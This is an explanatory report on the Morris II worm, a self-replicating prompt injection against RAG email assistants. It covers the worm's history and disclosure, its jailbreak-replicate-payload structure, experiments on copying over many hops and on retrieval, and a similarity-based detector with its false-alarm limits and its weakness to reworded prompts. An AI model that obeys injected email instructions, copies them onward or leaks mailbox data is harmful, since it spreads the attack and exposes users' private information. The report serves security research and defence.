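# Morris II: a self-replicating prompt injection worm for AI email assistants

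## Where the idea came from and how it was reported

Morris II is an experimental computer worm that consists of text (in one variant, a picture) inside an email. It targets AI email assistants, which use a language model to sort, draft or answer a person's email. When an assistant processes the email, the text causes the model to copy that text into an outgoing message, and the recipient's assistant can then do the same. Stav Cohen of the Technion in Haifa and Cornell Tech in New York, Ron Bitton of the software company Intuit and Ben Nassi of Cornell Tech built the worm and made it public in March 2024. In *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024), they used it to extract email addresses and phone numbers from a mailbox and, in a separate test, to pass on an advertisement. The worm has stayed in the laboratory, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (August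 2026) treats the work only as proof that such a worm is feasible.

### Email assistants and injected instructions

A language model has no access to a mailbox by itself, so the assistant has to paste the relevant emails into each request. Most mailboxes are too long to paste whole, and the common way to choose emails is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches stored documents that resemble the current request and gives them to the model with it. The assistant turns every stored email into a long list of numbers, computed so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. When a new email arrives, the assistant computes its list and fetches the k stored emails with the closest lists, where k is called the context size.

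In the test program that Cohen and colleagues wrote, each request began with a line assigning the model the role of email assistant, followed by the k stored emails and then the new email with an instruction to reply. The program then stored the new exchange so that later replies could draw on it. Storing exchanges is convenient for the user, but it also lets anyone who knows the user's address add a document to the store.

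How much of this a user sees depends on the product. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) distinguishes assistants that draft a reply for the user to edit, approve or discard from assistants that send the reply without user review. Both kinds retrieve emails in the same way, and either may include a hostile sender's email in the model's input.

The model receives the user's instructions and a stranger's email as one run of text. Nothing reliably marks where one stops and the other begins, so a sentence in the email that is worded as an instruction may work as one. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, as if the user had given them. *AgentWorm* (2026), a later study of self-spreading attacks, calls it a fundamental vulnerability of models that can use tools. Cohen and colleagues compare it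 with two older attacks: SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, and buffer overflow, where an attacker writes data into memory that the machine will run as code.

A model may not act on an instruction it receives, so attackers often add a jailbreak, which is text that gets a model to follow instructions it would normally refuse or ignore, for example by setting up a role-play with its own rules. Morris II combines a jailbreak with instructions to repeat the whole text in the output and to do something harmful. Cohen and colleagues call this combination an adversarial self-replicating prompt, and the harmful part is its payload.

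### Two things called an AI worm

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without needing to attach itself to a host program, as a virus does. Some worms depend on a careless user. ILOVEYOU, for example, spread in 2000 when people opened an email attachment. Others are zero-click, meaning they spread without the victim clicking on a link or attachment. Cohen and colleagues classed Morris II as zero-click because an assistant that automatically handles incoming mail will pass the text to the model even if its owner opens nothing.

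Morris II is named in homage to the Morris worm, because Cornell students developed both. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student in computer science, released the original worm on 2 November 1988, and it disrupted perhaps a tenth of the computers then on the Internet. He became the first person tried and convicted under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986.

Despite its name, Morris II works differently from the 1988 worm, which was a program that broke into computers. Morris II is a passage of text that sits in a mailbox and manipulates only what a language model writes next. Since 2024, researchers have also built a program much closer to the original, which breaks into machines and uses a language model to work out how. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) distinguishes this from the email worm, where the model is both the target and the medium through which the prompt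 spreads. In the newer kind of worm, the attacker uses the model to interpret the results of a network scan, put together an attack for the particular machine, obtain administrator access, and start a fresh copy of the program there. The worm in that paper ran on a local model, so no outside provider could have noticed the traffic or cut off the service.

Journalists use "AI worm" both for programs that break into machines and for worms that consist of a prompt, and they compare both to the Morris worm of 1988. Fortune's *A New AI-Powered Computer Worm Could Prove to Be the Stuff of Cybersecurity Nightmares* (2026) covered a program of the first kind and quoted an expert who made that comparison. The two kinds need different defences, because repairing the flaws in an operating system would hinder the first but do nothing about a prompt in an email. The rest of this report covers only worms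 that consist of a prompt.

### Was it the first?

The idea of a prompt that spreads itself by email is about a year older than Morris II. In February 2023, Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and four colleagues published *Not What You've Signed Up For*, the paper that introduced the term indirect prompt injection. They attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, and also built small applications in which an OpenAI model could call tools, including ones to read email, look up the address book and send email. The paper's list of threats included worming and data theft. In the worming scenario, an assistant processes an email that contains a hidden instruction, looks up the user's contacts and sends them messages that contain the same instruction. Any assistant that handles the contacts' email then processes the instruction too.

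Greshake and colleagues presented this only as a worked example. They gave no success rate for the copying and did not test whether the text survived a long chain of mailboxes. Their email worm also did not rely on an assistant later retrieving it from a store of old messages to answer an unrelated email.

In the abstract of the first version of the Morris II paper, Cohen and colleagues claimed to present "the first worm designed to target GenAI ecosystems", meaning networks of applications that run on generative AI and exchange messages with one another. They cited the 2023 paper as a source on indirect prompt injection and, in one line, credited it with "an initial discussion" of the possibility of such malware.

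That line gives Cohen and colleagues too little credit. The 2023 paper had already described the essential mechanism, including email as the carrier, so "first" is wrong if it means that nobody had thought of the idea before. But the claim looks fair in a narrower sense. Cohen and colleagues formally defined a self-replicating prompt and worked out how it could stay in a RAG database until a later email caused it to be retrieved. In the first version's text experiment, they made 250 requests per model and scored separately whether the assistant retrieved the poisoned email, whether the model copied the prompt exactly, and whether it produced the payload. As far as the published record shows, this 2024 work was the first systematic measurement of the attack.

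Cohen and colleagues later dropped the word "first", and the conclusion of their revised version introduces "a worm that targets GenAI ecosystems". Others have since claimed to be first with different qualifiers, and, as with Morris II, the claim means little without them. *AgentWorm* places Morris II among studies in "synthetic or narrowly scoped environments" and claims the first attack chain that runs from infection to repeated spreading in a production-scale system.

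### One paper, several versions

People who cite "the Morris II paper" may mean any of several texts, and the figures in them are not interchangeable. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi posted the first version to a preprint server on 5 March 2024. On 12 September 2024 they posted a companion paper, *Unleashing Worms and Extracting Data*, which presents the worm as one of two ways a jailbreak can make attacks on RAG systems worse. The other is the large-scale extraction of stored documents. On 30 January 2025, Cohen and colleagues replaced the March text with a revised version that keeps its basic idea but little of its evidence.

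| | First version (March 2024) | Revised version (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier of the prompt | Email text; image attachment | Email text |
| Emails in the main tests | 50 from one author's account for the text attack; 8 for the image attack | 2,000 from 20 employees of Enron |
| Models | GPT-4 and Gemini Pro for text; LLaVA for images | Mainly Gemini 1.5 Flash; three others in a test of repeated copying |
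| Spread over many hops | Not tested | 20 simulated hops |
| Defence | Suggestions only | A detector, the Virtual Donkey, built and tested |

The revised version drops the image attack, which steered the assistant into forwarding a message at once. That attack worked on a different principle from the text attack and required full access to the model's inner workings. Without it, the paper is only about RAG. The larger set of emails comes from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 and whose staff correspondence later became a standard research dataset. A hop is one passage of the prompt from an affected assistant to the next, and only the revised version follows the prompt over a series of hops. The detector compares what a model has written with the emails it received and raises an alarm when they overlap too much.

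A peer-reviewed version followed the same year at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), a major academic meeting. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2025) kept the main title, *Here Comes the AI Worm*, but changed the subtitle from "Unleashing Zero-click Worms that Target GenAI-Powered Applications" to "Preventing the Propagation of Adversarial Self-Replicating Prompts within GenAI Ecosystems". They also renamed the worm RAGworm and the detector DonkeyRail, which is why some recent papers, including *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, discuss the work without using the name Morris II.

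### What the companies replied

Before publication, Cohen and colleagues sent the paper to OpenAI and Google through their bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, although they stated that Morris II does not result from a bug in either company's AI service. Google replied on 30 January 2024 and classed the findings as intended behaviour. After more emails, Google's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, asked for a meeting to discuss the impact on Gemini and possible mitigations. Cohen and colleagues describe no reply from OpenAI in the first version of the paper. In the revised version, they report that they also informed LangChain, which supplies the software library the test program ran on.

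Google's request for a meeting suggests that at least some people there did not dismiss the report, even though the company's answer was "intended behaviour". That answer is defensible, because a model that repeats text on request is doing what its makers designed it to do. The danger arises when an application stores strangers' emails, feeds them to the model and sends out the result. But Google makes such applications too. In the revised version, Cohen and colleagues name Gemini for Google Workspace and Microsoft's Copilot as products that offer the drafting functions through which the worm would spread.

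An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that the researchers appeared to have found a way to exploit prompt-injection-type weaknesses, according to TechRadar's *Researchers create AI "worms" able to spread between systems*. Google did not comment to Wired.

### Headlines and test conditions

The public first heard of Morris II from Wired, before the preprint was posted. According to IT Brew's *AI Worms Demonstrate New Kind of Cyberattack* (2024), the researchers had shared the study and a demonstration exclusively with Wired, where Nassi described a kind of cyberattack "that hasn't been seen before". Security Boulevard's *Self-Replicating AI Malware is Here😱 #ComPromptMized* (2024) credits Matt Burgess with breaking the story in an article headlined "Here Come the AI Worms". The hashtag in Security Boulevard's headline comes from the paper's original title. Schneier (2024), in *LLM Prompt Injection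 Worm*, still cites the paper as "ComPromptMized", but the version posted on 5 March has a title almost identical to Wired's headline.

Other outlets followed within days. Dark Reading published *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* (2024) on 4 March, and IT Brew published a piece on 8 March that opens by comparing the news to a horror film. Bruce Schneier, a widely read computer security writer, was calmer. He called the worm "a natural extension of prompt injection" and added that it was neat to see one working. His assessment is about right, and it fits the history better than most of the news coverage did because it presents Morris II as the next step in a known line of attack.

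The worm never got out, although the headlines read as though it had. For the first version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues ran the victims as virtual machines on their own laptops and attacked an email program they had written themselves, starting from the code in a public tutorial. They say they avoided existing products so as not to release a worm. The text attack used the real GPT-4 and Gemini Pro through the companies' paid interfaces, but the experiments did not involve Gmail or Copilot. The same is true of the experiments in the revised version.

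Most reporters knew that the worm had been tested only in a lab, but mentioned it lower down in their articles. Dark Reading's article says in its second paragraph that the work took place "in a laboratory setting". IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI 'worm' targeting generative AI systems* states that nobody had seen the worm in the wild and that the researchers had not tried it on a publicly available assistant.

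Some of the errors are substantive. The phrase "Poisoning Models" in Dark Reading's headline is wrong if it means that the attack alters a model. The poisoned email goes into the assistant's database and leaves the model unchanged, so a user could in principle clear the infection by deleting the stored messages. TechRadar reported that the worm stole social security numbers and credit card details in testing. In the first version, the prompt asked for email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses, and the payload was scored on email addresses and phone numbers. Such an attack may well be able to steal card numbers from a mailbox that contains them, but the experiment did not test this.

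In the two preprint versions, the worm ran only on the researchers' own software, but that is no longer true of the project as a whole. Since the 2024 coverage, Cohen and colleagues have listed an end-to-end demonstration of RAGworm on Gemini Workspace, Google's commercial office suite, in the description of the code that accompanies their conference paper.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, also included the case in ATLAS, its public catalogue of techniques and case studies of attacks on AI systems. PromptRiskDB, a site that reproduces ATLAS entries, lists it as "Morris II Worm: RAG-Based Attack", dated 5 March 2024, as an example of prompt self-replication. The entry breaks the attack into steps, starting with the researchers testing prompts on public model interfaces and continuing to the email that enters the assistant's database. It classes the case as an exercise,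 the catalogue's term for a demonstration by researchers, rather than an incident with real victims.

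## How the prompt gets itself copied, and how copying can be detected

### The definition

Morris II can spread only if a language model that receives the prompt writes it out again. In the first version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues therefore defined a self-replicating prompt by what the model does with it. With G for the model and x for the prompt, the simplest form is:

G(x) → x

The model receives x and produces x. This form suits the image attack, in which the picture is itself the unwanted advertisement and has the prompt embedded in its pixels. For text they gave a second form:

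G(w ‖ x ‖ y) → payload ‖ x

The sign ‖ means joining pieces of text end to end, and w and y are the text surrounding the prompt in the model's input. The output must contain the prompt and the payload but can leave out w and y.

In the companion paper of September 2024, and again in the revised version, Cohen and colleagues split the prompt into its working parts:

G(pre₁ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ suf₁) → pre₂ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p₂ ‖ suf₂

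- j is the jailbreak, which in Morris II sets up a role-play.
- r is the instruction to replicate the text.
- m is the malicious instruction, such as a request to list private data.
- p₂ is the payload that the model produces by following m, such as the list itself.
- pre and suf are harmless text before and after the prompt.

The payload has a subscript, unlike j, r and m, because the model generates a new payload each time from the emails it is given. The other three parts must appear unchanged in the output. To describe a longer chain, the researchers feed each output back into the model and require that the output after n − 1 calls still contain j, r and m, together with a payload pₙ.

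Morris II puts a marker at each end of the passage to be copied. The copying instruction, r, only has to refer to everything between the markers, so the passage doesn't need to contain a copy of itself. Both versions of the worm ask for two copies. The first version puts them at the start of the reply, while the revised version has the model answer the email normally first, which makes the result look less odd at a glance. Cohen and colleagues consider the jailbreak, j, the only difficult part to write, and they point out that people share jailbreaks freely online.

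### A harmless example

Suppose Ada emails Ben about a garden club and adds a note in three parts. In part j, she asks Ben's assistant to act as the club secretary. In r, she asks it to repeat the whole note in anything it writes as secretary, and in m, she asks it to name one flower that appears in the other emails.

A week later, Ben has his assistant draft an email to Carla about lunch. The assistant includes several emails in the request, among them Ada's and one that mentions tulips. If the attack works, the model writes a line about lunch (pre₂), then Ada's note word for word (j, r and m), then "tulip" (p₂). Ben sends the email without reading to the end.

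Carla's assistant later drafts a message to Dev, and Ben's email is among those it includes. This second call produces a line for Dev (pre₃), the same note (r), and "rose" (p₃), because Carla's mailbox has an email about roses. The mention of lunch is gone and the flower is different, but the note is unchanged. If the model had left out the note, Dev would have received just the name of a flower, and the chain would have ended with him.

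### Code passed off as data

In the first version, Cohen and colleagues compare prompts to program code. An ordinary prompt is code that makes the model output data, such as a reply to a customer, while a self-replicating prompt makes it output more code, which the next assistant stores as if it were ordinary correspondence. They therefore compare the attack to SQL injection and buffer overflow. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) groups prompt injection with the same two attacks.

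Prompt injection has a similar cause to SQL injection, but the comparison is misleading about the cure. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database never runs that text. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models offer no such separation. He explains that a model only ever predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can mark some of that text as data, which makes an attack harder, but the model may still act on it. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

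### Twenty hops through Enron mailboxes

For the revised version, Cohen and colleagues wrote a small email client with LangChain and filled it with Enron emails. They chose 20 employees at random and gave each a separate database of 100 emails, 50 received and 50 sent. The client could prompt the model to draft a new email from a subject line, expand a short draft, or reply to an incoming message. Each time, it pasted k emails from the employee's database into the request. Most of the tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash to write the emails.

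The hop test measured how long the prompt survives when each model call works on the output of the previous one. The researchers put the 20 employees in a random order and started with the first. They took the subject line of one of that employee's sent emails and had the model draft a new email on that subject, with the poisoned email among the k emails in the request. They then treated the draft as an email to the second employee, included it in that employee's request, and continued through the rest of the order. They used 50 random orders of the 20 employees, for a total of 1,000 model calls.

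A hop counted as a success if the output contained the exact prompt and some private data. For context sizes from 10 to 100 emails, the success rate stayed above 90% until the 11th hop. It then fell to between 40% and 80% by the 20th hop, depending on the context size.

Cohen and colleagues attribute the decline to the randomness of the model's output, but copying also seems to have become less reliable further down the chain. If 90% of chains survive 11 hops and every hop is equally risky, about 1% are lost per hop, and about 83% should survive 20 hops. The measured rates were lower. One possible cause is repeated text cluttering the model's input. The prompt asks for two copies, so from the second hop on the model receives the passage at least twice.

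Even so, a copying rate of over 90% across eleven hops is a strong result for the attacker, because a worm that reaches several people from each mailbox does not need long chains. But the test measured only copying, because the researchers placed the poisoned email in the request at every hop. In a real mailbox, the assistant would first have to retrieve the email, and often would not.

They also repeated the test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, at a context size of 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied the prompt and produced the payload almost 100% of the time throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64% by the 20th hop. All four models date from 2024 and have since been replaced, so the ranking is out of date, though *AgentWorm* shows that injected text could still spread between agents in 2026. The size of the gap is still useful because it shows that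 the same prompt can be much more contagious in one assistant than in another. A model that reproduces text faithfully, which is normally desirable, may spread the worm more effectively.

### Why the copying scores are a lower bound

In both versions of the paper, an output scores 1 for replication only if it contains an exact copy of the prompt, so a copy with one changed word scores 0. Cohen and colleagues call the result a lower bound, since an altered copy may work just as well. For example, the first version of the paper prints a reply by Gemini that contains two copies of the prompt, and the second copy lacks an "and" that the first one has. The second copy would probably still work.

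Payload scoring is much more lenient. An output gets full marks if it contains a single genuine item of private data, even if the model missed everything else or made up the rest. The combined scores may therefore understate how well the prompt spreads, and they do not measure how much data it steals.

### The Virtual Donkey

The same exact copying that keeps the worm alive also makes it conspicuous. If j, r and m must appear in both the input and the output, a program can look for long stretches of text that the two have in common. In the revised version, Cohen and colleagues built a detector on this idea and called it the Virtual Donkey, after a weapon in the video game *Worms*. It runs after the model has written an email and before the email goes out:

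1. The detector takes the model's output and all the emails in the request, both the retrieved ones and any new email that needs an answer.
2. It compares the output with each of those emails using three standard measures of overlap. BLEU counts short runs of words that appear in both texts. METEOR does something similar but also gives credit for partial matches. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both, even with other words in between.
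3. For each measure, it keeps only the highest score. The worm needs only one poisoned email, and an average over ten emails would hide it.
4. It passes the three scores to a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each score a weight, adds them up and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.
5. If the number is above a set threshold, the detector warns the user, who decides whether to send the email.

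None of this needs another call to a language model, so detection is fast and takes little compute. Cohen and colleagues renamed the detector DonkeyRail in their 2025 conference paper, and report that it adds a delay of 7.6 to 38.3 milliseconds, depending on how many emails the assistant retrieves.

To train and test the Virtual Donkey, the researchers generated 10,000 replies from the mailboxes of 100 Enron employees. Half came from ordinary requests, and half from requests in which they had replaced one of the ten emails with the poisoned one. They trained the classifier on 70% of the replies and tested it on the rest.

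At the default threshold of 0.5, the detector caught every worm reply and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the harmless ones. The researchers then raised the threshold as far as they could without missing a worm, which lowered the false alarms to 1.5%. In the abstract, Cohen and colleagues give this result as 1.0 for true positives and 0.015 for false positives. METEOR alone did slightly better, with 1.2% false alarms, so adding the other two measures did not help here.

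All the worm replies in that test came from a single prompt, the one used in training, so Cohen and colleagues also tested other payloads, 20 jailbreaks that the classifier had not seen, and 1,500 emails from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State. For these tests they report the AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random worm reply a higher score than a random harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Depending on the overlap measures used, the AUC was 0.96 to 1.0 for the unseen jailbreaks and 0.79 to 0.97 for the Clinton emails.

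Those figures look reassuring, but the error rates in the paper's appendix are easier to judge. The rates below are for the logistic regression with all three measures.

| Test | Worms caught at default threshold | False alarms at default threshold | False alarms if every worm is to be caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, Enron emails | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Payload: cowboy persona | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
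| Payload: phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Payload: shop advertisement | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| Unseen jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Clinton emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

At the default threshold, the detector works well on new jailbreaks and payloads. It is weaker on the Clinton emails, where it flags about one harmless reply in eight. Cohen and colleagues treat a perfect detection rate as essential for stopping the worm, but in most of the new conditions the detector cannot achieve one without too many false alarms. The labels may be part of the reason. The researchers appear to have counted every reply to a poisoned request as a worm, but if the model failed to copy the prompt in a few cases, those replies contained nothing to detect.

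### When most warnings are false

Even the best figure, 1.5%, is less comfortable than it sounds, because almost all email is harmless. Suppose that assistants in a large company write 100,000 emails and that 10 of them contain the worm. A detector that catches every worm raises 10 correct warnings. It also flags 1.5% of the other 99,990 emails, which makes about 1,500 false warnings. Fewer than 1 warning in 150 is then genuine:

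10 / (10 + 1,500) ≈ 0.7%

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about systems that detect break-ins on computer networks. It finds that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is what limits their usefulness.

False warnings are a modest burden for a single user, since Cohen and colleagues put the rate at one in about 66 generated emails and checking a draft takes a few seconds. But someone who has dismissed a hundred false warnings will probably dismiss the next one too, even if it is correct. The detector would be more useful in the middle of an outbreak, because half of the warnings are correct once about 1 email in 70 contains the worm. An administrator could also watch for a sudden rise in warnings across a company, which would suggest an outbreak even if most individual warnings were false.

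All of these figures are for attackers who do not know about the detector. Cohen and colleagues state that they did not test adaptive attacks, in which the attacker redesigns the prompt to get past the defence, and they say the Virtual Donkey makes an attack harder but does not rule it out. This gap is serious because the detector measures shared wording, and an instruction can be reworded without losing its effect. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) examines this limit of text-similarity detectors, using effective instructions with little overlap in wording and harmless replies with a lot of overlap.

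### Other ways to stop the copying

The first version of the paper has no detector but suggests that the assistant or the model's provider rephrase every output, so that no exact copy of the prompt gets through. This would break a prompt that depends on its exact wording, but it would also alter every legitimate quotation, address and contract clause in the user's mail. A good paraphrase might also preserve the prompt's instructions.

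In the revised version, Cohen and colleagues review four alternatives to the Virtual Donkey. A second language model could judge whether each input and output contains signs of a self-replicating prompt. This is probably the most flexible option because the judge could recognise an instruction in new wording, but it adds the cost and delay of another model call to every email. A length limit would flag long emails, because jailbreaks tend to be long. It would also flag many harmless emails, and attackers could shorten their prompts. Jailbreak detectors look for familiar patterns and tend to miss new ones. David C is similarly wary of blocking known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase them in endless ways.

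The fourth alternative is to limit what the assistant stores. It could keep only emails from approved senders, or only those that the user wrote or answered. In the companion paper, Cohen and colleagues judge this to be the only one of six defences that prevents the worm. They judge that length limits, human review, automatic classifiers and a minimum similarity for retrieval only reduce the risk, and that limiting the number of requests per user does nothing against it. Limiting storage makes the assistant less helpful, because it can no longer draw on much of the user's incoming mail.

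Some forms of this defence can still fail. A list of approved senders would keep out a stranger's email, but after the first hop the worm arrives from a colleague who is probably on the list. Storing only the user's own emails would keep out the colleague's email too, but the prompt could still enter the database through a reply. When the assistant drafts a reply to a poisoned email, the request includes that email even if it was never stored. The model may copy the prompt into the reply, which the assistant would then store as the user's own writing. To prevent this, the assistant would have to check its drafts for copied instructions before storing or sending them.

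## How the worm moves between mailboxes and what it carries

For the worm to spread, the assistant has to fetch the poisoned email from its store while the user is dealing with something else, and then copy the worm.

### One email, three mailboxes

Suppose an attacker writes to Ben, whose assistant works in the way Cohen and colleagues assume:

1. The attacker's email has an ordinary opening, such as a request for a meeting, followed by the self-replicating prompt.
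2. Ben's assistant stores the email with the rest of his correspondence. His mailbox now contains the worm.
3. A few days later, Carla emails Ben a question. The assistant fetches the k stored emails that most resemble hers, and the attacker's email is among them.
4. The model reads Carla's question and the k emails. It writes a reply that contains an answer, the prompt, and some private data from Ben's other emails.
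5. The reply goes to Carla, either automatically or after Ben approves it.
6. Carla's assistant stores the reply, so her mailbox contains the worm too. The cycle can restart from step 3 when someone writes to her.

In the first version, Cohen and colleagues call this spread passive, because nothing leaves Ben's mailbox until another email happens to make the assistant retrieve the poisoned one. In the revised version, step 4 can also begin when Ben asks for a new email or an expanded draft.

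According to the revised version, an application is at risk if it has four properties:

- It accepts messages from users.
- It keeps adding new data to its database.
- It can exchange messages with other people's copies of the same application.
- It relies on RAG to write those messages.

An assistant that only summarises incoming mail lacks the last property. It could store the prompt and might even follow it, but would not send it on. The third property may be stricter than necessary, since email passes between rival products. Carla's assistant could come from a different company, as long as it also stores her mail and its model also follows the prompt. Cohen and colleagues think some personal assistants, such as Siri, already have all four properties.

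### What "zero-click" leaves to the user

"Zero-click" is a fair description of how the worm gets into Ben's mailbox, because he doesn't have to open anything.

It is a less fair description of how the worm leaves his mailbox. In the revised version, the worm spreads when Ben asks for the draft and then sends it. It can spread without him only if the assistant replies without review. In the first version, Cohen and colleagues accept that human approval can stop the worm when the assistant only suggests replies, but they consider it bad practice to rely on users to make up for a system's weaknesses.

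A user who reads the whole draft would probably notice, because a block of strange instructions appears twice after the normal reply, followed by a list of private details. An attacker could hide the instructions with invisible characters, but Cohen and colleagues concede in the revised version that the list would still be visible. However, they point out in the companion paper that people get tired and come to trust the software.

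Reviewing drafts before they are sent slows the worm in proportion to how often users do it. If users send one draft in ten without reading it and catch every bad draft among the rest, a worm that would have spread with every fifth email spreads with every fiftieth. Deleting a bad draft still leaves the attacker's email in the store, and it may turn up in the next request.

### The first test: fifty emails

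For the first version, Cohen and colleagues took 50 real emails, 25 received and 25 sent, from one author's academic account. They had the assistant answer each received email in turn, each time storing the other 49 emails together with the poisoned one. They repeated this at ten context sizes, from k = 5 to k = 50, for 250 requests each to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro.

A larger k makes it more likely that the poisoned email is in the request. But the prompt is then a small part of a long input, and the models followed it less reliably. Gemini's results show the trade-off:

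| Context size (k) | Assistant retrieved the poisoned email | Model copied the prompt and listed private data | Spread, as estimated by Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | Once in 10–20 emails |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | Once in 2–5 emails |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | About once in 10 emails |

The third column counts only requests that contained the poisoned email. To get the rate of spread, Cohen and colleagues multiply the two percentages. In the middle row, retrieval rises with k while copying falls, so the low end of one range belongs with the high end of the other:

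0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, or about one email in six

0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, or about one email in four

This is somewhat slower than the "once in any 2-5 emails" that Cohen and colleagues give. The worm would need about 60% retrieval and 80% copying at the same context size to infect every second email. A value of k between 20 and 30 may have done better than 20 or 30, but one in two emails looks optimistic.

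GPT-4 also copied the prompt every time at k = 5 and k = 10, but its copying rate then dropped to between 30% and 50%. For k = 35 to 50, the paper gives a second set of GPT-4 figures that contradicts the first. The copying, retrieval and error rates in this second set are identical to Gemini's, so it may be an editing mistake. GPT-4 copied the prompt equally well wherever the poisoned email appeared in the request, whereas for Gemini the email's position mattered a great deal at k = 30 and k = 50.

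The trade-off may be due largely to the models of early 2024. In the later hop test, Gemini 1.5 Flash copied the prompt reliably for the first 11 hops even with 100 emails in the request. If newer models handle long inputs well, a developer who raises k to give the assistant more context also makes it more likely to spread the worm.

### The second test: 3,000 drafts

The revised version repeats the experiment on a larger scale, with the same 20 Enron mailboxes as the hop test. Cohen and colleagues added the poisoned email to each mailbox. For each employee, the assistant wrote 50 new emails from subject lines, expanded the text of 50 emails and answered 50 incoming ones, for a total of 1,000 runs per drafting method and 3,000 overall.

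At k = 20, the worm succeeded in about 20% of the replies and expanded drafts, meaning that the assistant retrieved the poisoned email and the model both copied the prompt and listed some private data. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the worm should reach a new client with every fifth email a user sends or receives. The worm succeeded less often in new emails written from a subject line. The poisoned email opened with a paragraph about Enron, and the subject lines resembled it less because they did not contain the company's name.

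The researchers tested how much the opening matters by putting five openings, each 63 words long, in front of the same prompt. They used the first paragraph of Wikipedia's article on Enron, a request to meet, a message of congratulations, a note about a sales report and a request to extend a deadline. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the stored emails, it included the email with the Wikipedia opening 77.1% of the time and the one with the congratulations 19.5% of the time.

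The embedding method, which turns each email into its list of numbers, made a similar difference. With 60% of the store fetched, a Google method retrieved the Wikipedia version 57.1% of the time, while three methods from another family, GTE, retrieved it 34.7%, 34.0% and 19.9% of the time. Of the three GTE methods, the one that produces the shortest lists had the lowest rate. An attacker normally doesn't know which method the victim's assistant uses and can't change it.

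### Compared with picking emails at random

Neither preprint version gives a baseline for these retrieval rates. An assistant that picked k emails at random from a store of N would include the poisoned email with probability k/N. The last column below lists this probability for comparison with the measured rates.

| Test | Share of the store fetched | Measured retrieval | Retrieval by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
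| First version, k = 5–15 | 10–30% | 5–10% | 10–30% |
| First version, k = 20–30 | 40–60% | 20–60% | 40–60% |
| First version, k = 35–50 | 70–100% | 65–100% | 70–100% |
| Revised version, Wikipedia opening | 70% | 77.1% | 70% |
| Revised version, congratulations | 70% | 19.5% | 70% |
| Revised version, Google embedding | 60% | 57.1% | 60% |
| Revised version, weakest GTE embedding | 60% | 19.9% | 60% |

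Only the Wikipedia opening at 70% clearly beats chance, and not by much. The main result of the revised version also looks close to chance. Each store held 100 emails, not counting the one being processed, so a random choice of 20 would include the poisoned one a fifth of the time. If the model then copied it every time, the success rate would be 20%, which is about what the researchers measured. The experiments show that a model will usually obey the prompt once it receives it, but not that the poisoned email is especially likely to be retrieved.

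Real mailboxes are much bigger. In a store of 5,000 emails, a random choice of 20 includes any particular one 0.4% of the time, or once in 250 requests. Cohen and colleagues report in their 2025 conference paper that each client compromises 20 new ones within one to three days, depending on how many emails it sends. Those 20 infections take at least 100 emails at a rate of one per five emails, but 5,000 at a rate of one per 250, which is years of correspondence for many people.

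In large stores, a poisoned email may be retrieved even less often than chance would predict. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, planted malicious text in 11 standard document collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents, and checked whether it appeared among the top five results for ordinary questions. Without special preparation, it never did. They also report that poisoned emails beginning with a company description from Wikipedia were effectively never retrieved in their setting.

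But an attacker who can guess what the victim will ask about can tailor the text to that question. When Chang and colleagues tailored text this way, it reached the top five nearly every time in most of the collections. They also planted tailored worm emails in an Enron mailbox. The assistant always retrieved them, but in the most successful variant GPT-4o passed on the copying instructions in only 18% of runs, compared with 64% for the smaller GPT-4o mini.

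This suggests that Morris II attacks would target one organisation at a time. Cohen and colleagues conclude the same from the Wikipedia result, since naming a company makes the email resemble more of that company's correspondence. The name alone probably does little to get the email retrieved, because so many of the competing emails are about the same company. A subject that staff keep asking about, such as expenses or payroll, should work better.

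But the opening helps only with the first hop, because the model copies the prompt and not the text in front of it. When Carla's assistant stores Ben's email, that email opens with whatever Ben's assistant told her. This could help the worm if she returns to the subject, or hurt it if she never does. The retrieval tests don't measure this effect, because the researchers placed the original poisoned email in every mailbox.

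They also placed only one copy in each mailbox. In an outbreak, a mailbox would collect several, from different colleagues and from the user's own infected replies. With ten copies in a store of 5,000 emails, a random choice of 20 would include at least one copy about 4% of the time. Large mailboxes would slow the start of an outbreak considerably, but would slow it less once the worm is common among people who write to each other.

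### An advertisement that gets forwarded

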